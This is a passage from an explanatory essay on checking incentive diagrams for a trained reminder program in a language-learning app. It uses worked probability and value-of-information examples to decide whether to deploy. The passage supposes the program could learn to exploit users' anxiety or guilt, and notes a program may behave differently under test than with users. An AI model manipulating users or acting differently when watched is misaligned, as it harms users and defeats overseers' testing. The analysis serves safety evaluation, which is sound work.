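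Kaptein tested averaging in 6,400 simulation runs. Each run generated between 10 and 500 data points in which *X* caused *Y* or *Y* caused *X*. A causal discovery method analyzed 100 resampled versions of the data, and the share that favored each direction served as its probability. Choosing how strongly to intervene on *X* by averaging over both directions, rather than picking the likelier one, reduced the loss by 0.103 on average. The reduction was 0.144 with one method and 0.062 with another. It tended to be smaller with more data, because the probabilities moved closer to 0 or 1, and it roughly halved when interventions were penalized more heavily.

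These figures probably overstate the benefit, because the scoring favors small interventions. The paper's score compares the chosen action with the best one, then adds the cost of intervening, even though the best action already takes that cost into account. Suppose *X* causes *Y*, the effect is 2, the cost is at its higher setting, and the data give the correct direction a probability of 0.8. An analyst who picks that direction and knows the size of the effect chooses the best action, 0.71, and gets a loss of 0.46. An analyst who averages intervenes too little, choosing 0.57, but gets a lower loss of 0.30.

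The simulated data also had curved relationships or uneven noise, which the discovery methods need to tell cause from effect. Kaptein acknowledges that no method works well when *X* has only two values, and that there is no general way to calculate the probability of a structure. In an incentive analysis, those probabilities will usually have to come from people's judgment.

### A procedure for incentive diagrams

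A designer can apply these ideas to an incentive diagram in five steps:

1. State the verdict and the decision that depends on it.
2. List the modeling choices that an informed person could dispute, including the arrows that the diagram omits.
3. Draw at least one alternative for each choice, and note the reasons for it.
4. Record the verdict from every diagram and mark the reversals.
5. For each reversal, ask whether the designer would act differently if that alternative were right. Investigate only those where the answer is yes.

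Suppose a language-learning app has a program that chooses which reminder to send each user, and training rewards the program if the user does a lesson that day. The company doesn't want the program to make users anxious. Its analysts draw two arrows, reminder → lesson today and reminder → anxiety. They think anxiety builds up too slowly to affect the same day's lesson, so no path leads from anxiety to the utility. The graph therefore rules out an instrumental control incentive on anxiety.

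| Disputed choice | Alternative | Incentive on anxiety | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing arrow | add anxiety → lesson today | admitted | yes |
| Time span | add a utility node for next week's lessons, which anxiety affects | admitted | yes |
| Level of detail | merge anxiety with enthusiasm, which affects lessons, into "mood" | admitted, but on mood | perhaps a false alarm |
| Utility | the program has learned to seek replies, which depend only on the reminder | ruled out | no |
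| Node type | treat the lesson as a decision by the user, with goals of their own | the single-agent test doesn't apply | unclear |
| Learned parts | reward predicted lessons, using a predictor fitted to past users | ruled out | no, but the system may still exploit anxiety |

The last row has the same ambiguity as the recommender's two click predictors, so the company should not rely on the graph's verdict there.

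Several of these alternatives are easy to settle. The analysts can split "mood" again. Engineers can look up whether the reward comes from a learned predictor, and whether anyone selects versions of the program by how many lessons users do over several weeks. Even if they find neither, the missing arrow still matters, because it is a claim about people that nobody can check by reading the code.

### Whether a reversal should change the decision

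Suppose deploying the program is worth 30 to the company if the program is benign and −70 if it manipulates users, and not deploying is worth 0. For now, assume that the program manipulates users if the missing arrow exists and is benign if it doesn't. If the company assigns a probability of 0.2 to the arrow existing, the expected value of deploying is 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 70 = 10.

If the company could learn the structure first, it would deploy the program only if it were benign, for an expected value of 0.8 × 30 = 24. A decisive test is therefore worth up to 14. Calculating the value of information within each structure and then averaging would give zero, because an analyst who assumes a structure has nothing to learn about it. This is an extreme version of the mistake behind the figure of £8.

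If the probability of manipulation is *p*, deploying has an expected value of 30 − 100*p*, which is negative once *p* exceeds 0.3. A company that picked the likelier structure would deploy whenever *p* was below 0.5. At *p* = 0.4, for example, it would deploy at an expected loss of 10, while a company that averaged over the structures would not deploy.

The company's estimate of 0.2 isn't far below 0.3, and people often put too much trust in such estimates. In one experiment that Slovic and colleagues describe, participants judged which of two causes of death was more common and gave odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right only 73% of the time. In another experiment, participants first heard a 20-minute lecture on probability and odds, and they were right 83% of the time when they gave odds of at least 50 to 1. Analysts may do better on their own diagrams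 than laypeople on causes of death, but a claim to be 99% sure that no arrow is missing still deserves some suspicion.

A more realistic calculation separates the structure from the behavior, because an admitted incentive is only a possible one. Suppose there is a 0.4 probability that anxiety affects the same day's lesson, and the program has a 50% chance of learning to exploit this if it does. The overall probability of manipulation is still 0.2, so deploying without further evidence is worth 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 70 = 10. Now suppose an experiment could settle only whether the arrow exists. If the arrow were absent, the company would deploy, which contributes an expected gain of 0.6 × 30 = 18. If it were present, the company wouldn't deploy, because deploying would be worth 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 70 = −20. The experiment is therefore worth up to 18 − 10 = 8.

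The company could also test the trained program directly. A test that caught 80% of manipulative programs and wrongly flagged 10% of benign ones would be worth up to 8.8, slightly more than certainty about the arrow.

### Alternatives that nobody has listed

There are too many alternative structures to draw them all by hand. The diagram of the original recommender has five variables, which can form 29,281 different acyclic graphs, or 1,024 if the order of events is fixed.

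Adding arrows never removes an instrumental control incentive, so the analyst can avoid most of this work by drawing one graph with every arrow the team can't rule out. If this full graph doesn't admit the incentive, neither does any graph made by deleting some of its arrows. If the full graph does admit the incentive, the analyst can delete arrows to find out which ones the verdict depends on. This shortcut doesn't work for response incentives or value of information, because an extra information link can remove them.

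Drawing all the doubtful arrows together also reveals reversals that need more than one change. Suppose reminders make users feel guilty and guilt drives them to do lessons. Adding only the arrow into guilt or only the arrow out of it creates no path through guilt, so an analyst who tests one arrow at a time will find no incentive to make users feel guilty. Similarly, on Phillips's board, the old product came out ahead only if all three objectors were right.

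This graph still can't include a variable that nobody has thought of. The company can allow for that by reserving some probability, *q*, for unlisted structures and assuming that manipulation is certain under them. If the listed structures share the rest in the same proportions as before, the probability of manipulation is 0.2(1 − *q*) + *q*, which reaches 0.3 when *q* is 0.125. The company should therefore ask whether it is at least 87.5% sure that its list contains the true structure. The fault-tree experiments suggest that most people's first answer will be too confident.

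Verdicts from diagrams with different variables are hard to average, because a verdict about "mood" and a verdict about "anxiety" concern different things. "Admits an incentive" also isn't a number, so it can't be averaged until someone estimates how likely the behavior is. The company can avoid both problems by asking each diagram's author for the probability of the same measurable outcome, such as a rise in users' average score on a particular anxiety questionnaire, and averaging those probabilities.

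Disagreements about values should be left out of the average. Two people who disagree about whether a guilt-inducing reminder counts as manipulation may still agree on every arrow and every prediction. Giving each view a weight of one half would hide their disagreement in a single number. The company can instead show the decision separately under each view.

The diagrams may also all be wrong. Averaging over them then may not give the best decision, and weights based on past data may favor whichever wrong diagram happened to fit. More data may not help if the graphs are observationally equivalent. Tests of the trained program are useful because they don't require any of the diagrams to be right, although a program may behave differently in a test than with users.

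The company could also look for an option that works reasonably well whichever diagram is right. Suppose it can restrict the program to reminders that its staff have approved, and that doing so is worth 15 under every structure. That is better than the 10 it expects from the unrestricted program, which would be the better choice only if the probability of manipulation were below 0.15. A decisive test would still be worth up to 12. But the value of 15 also depends on the assumption that the staff can recognize which reminders will make people anxious.
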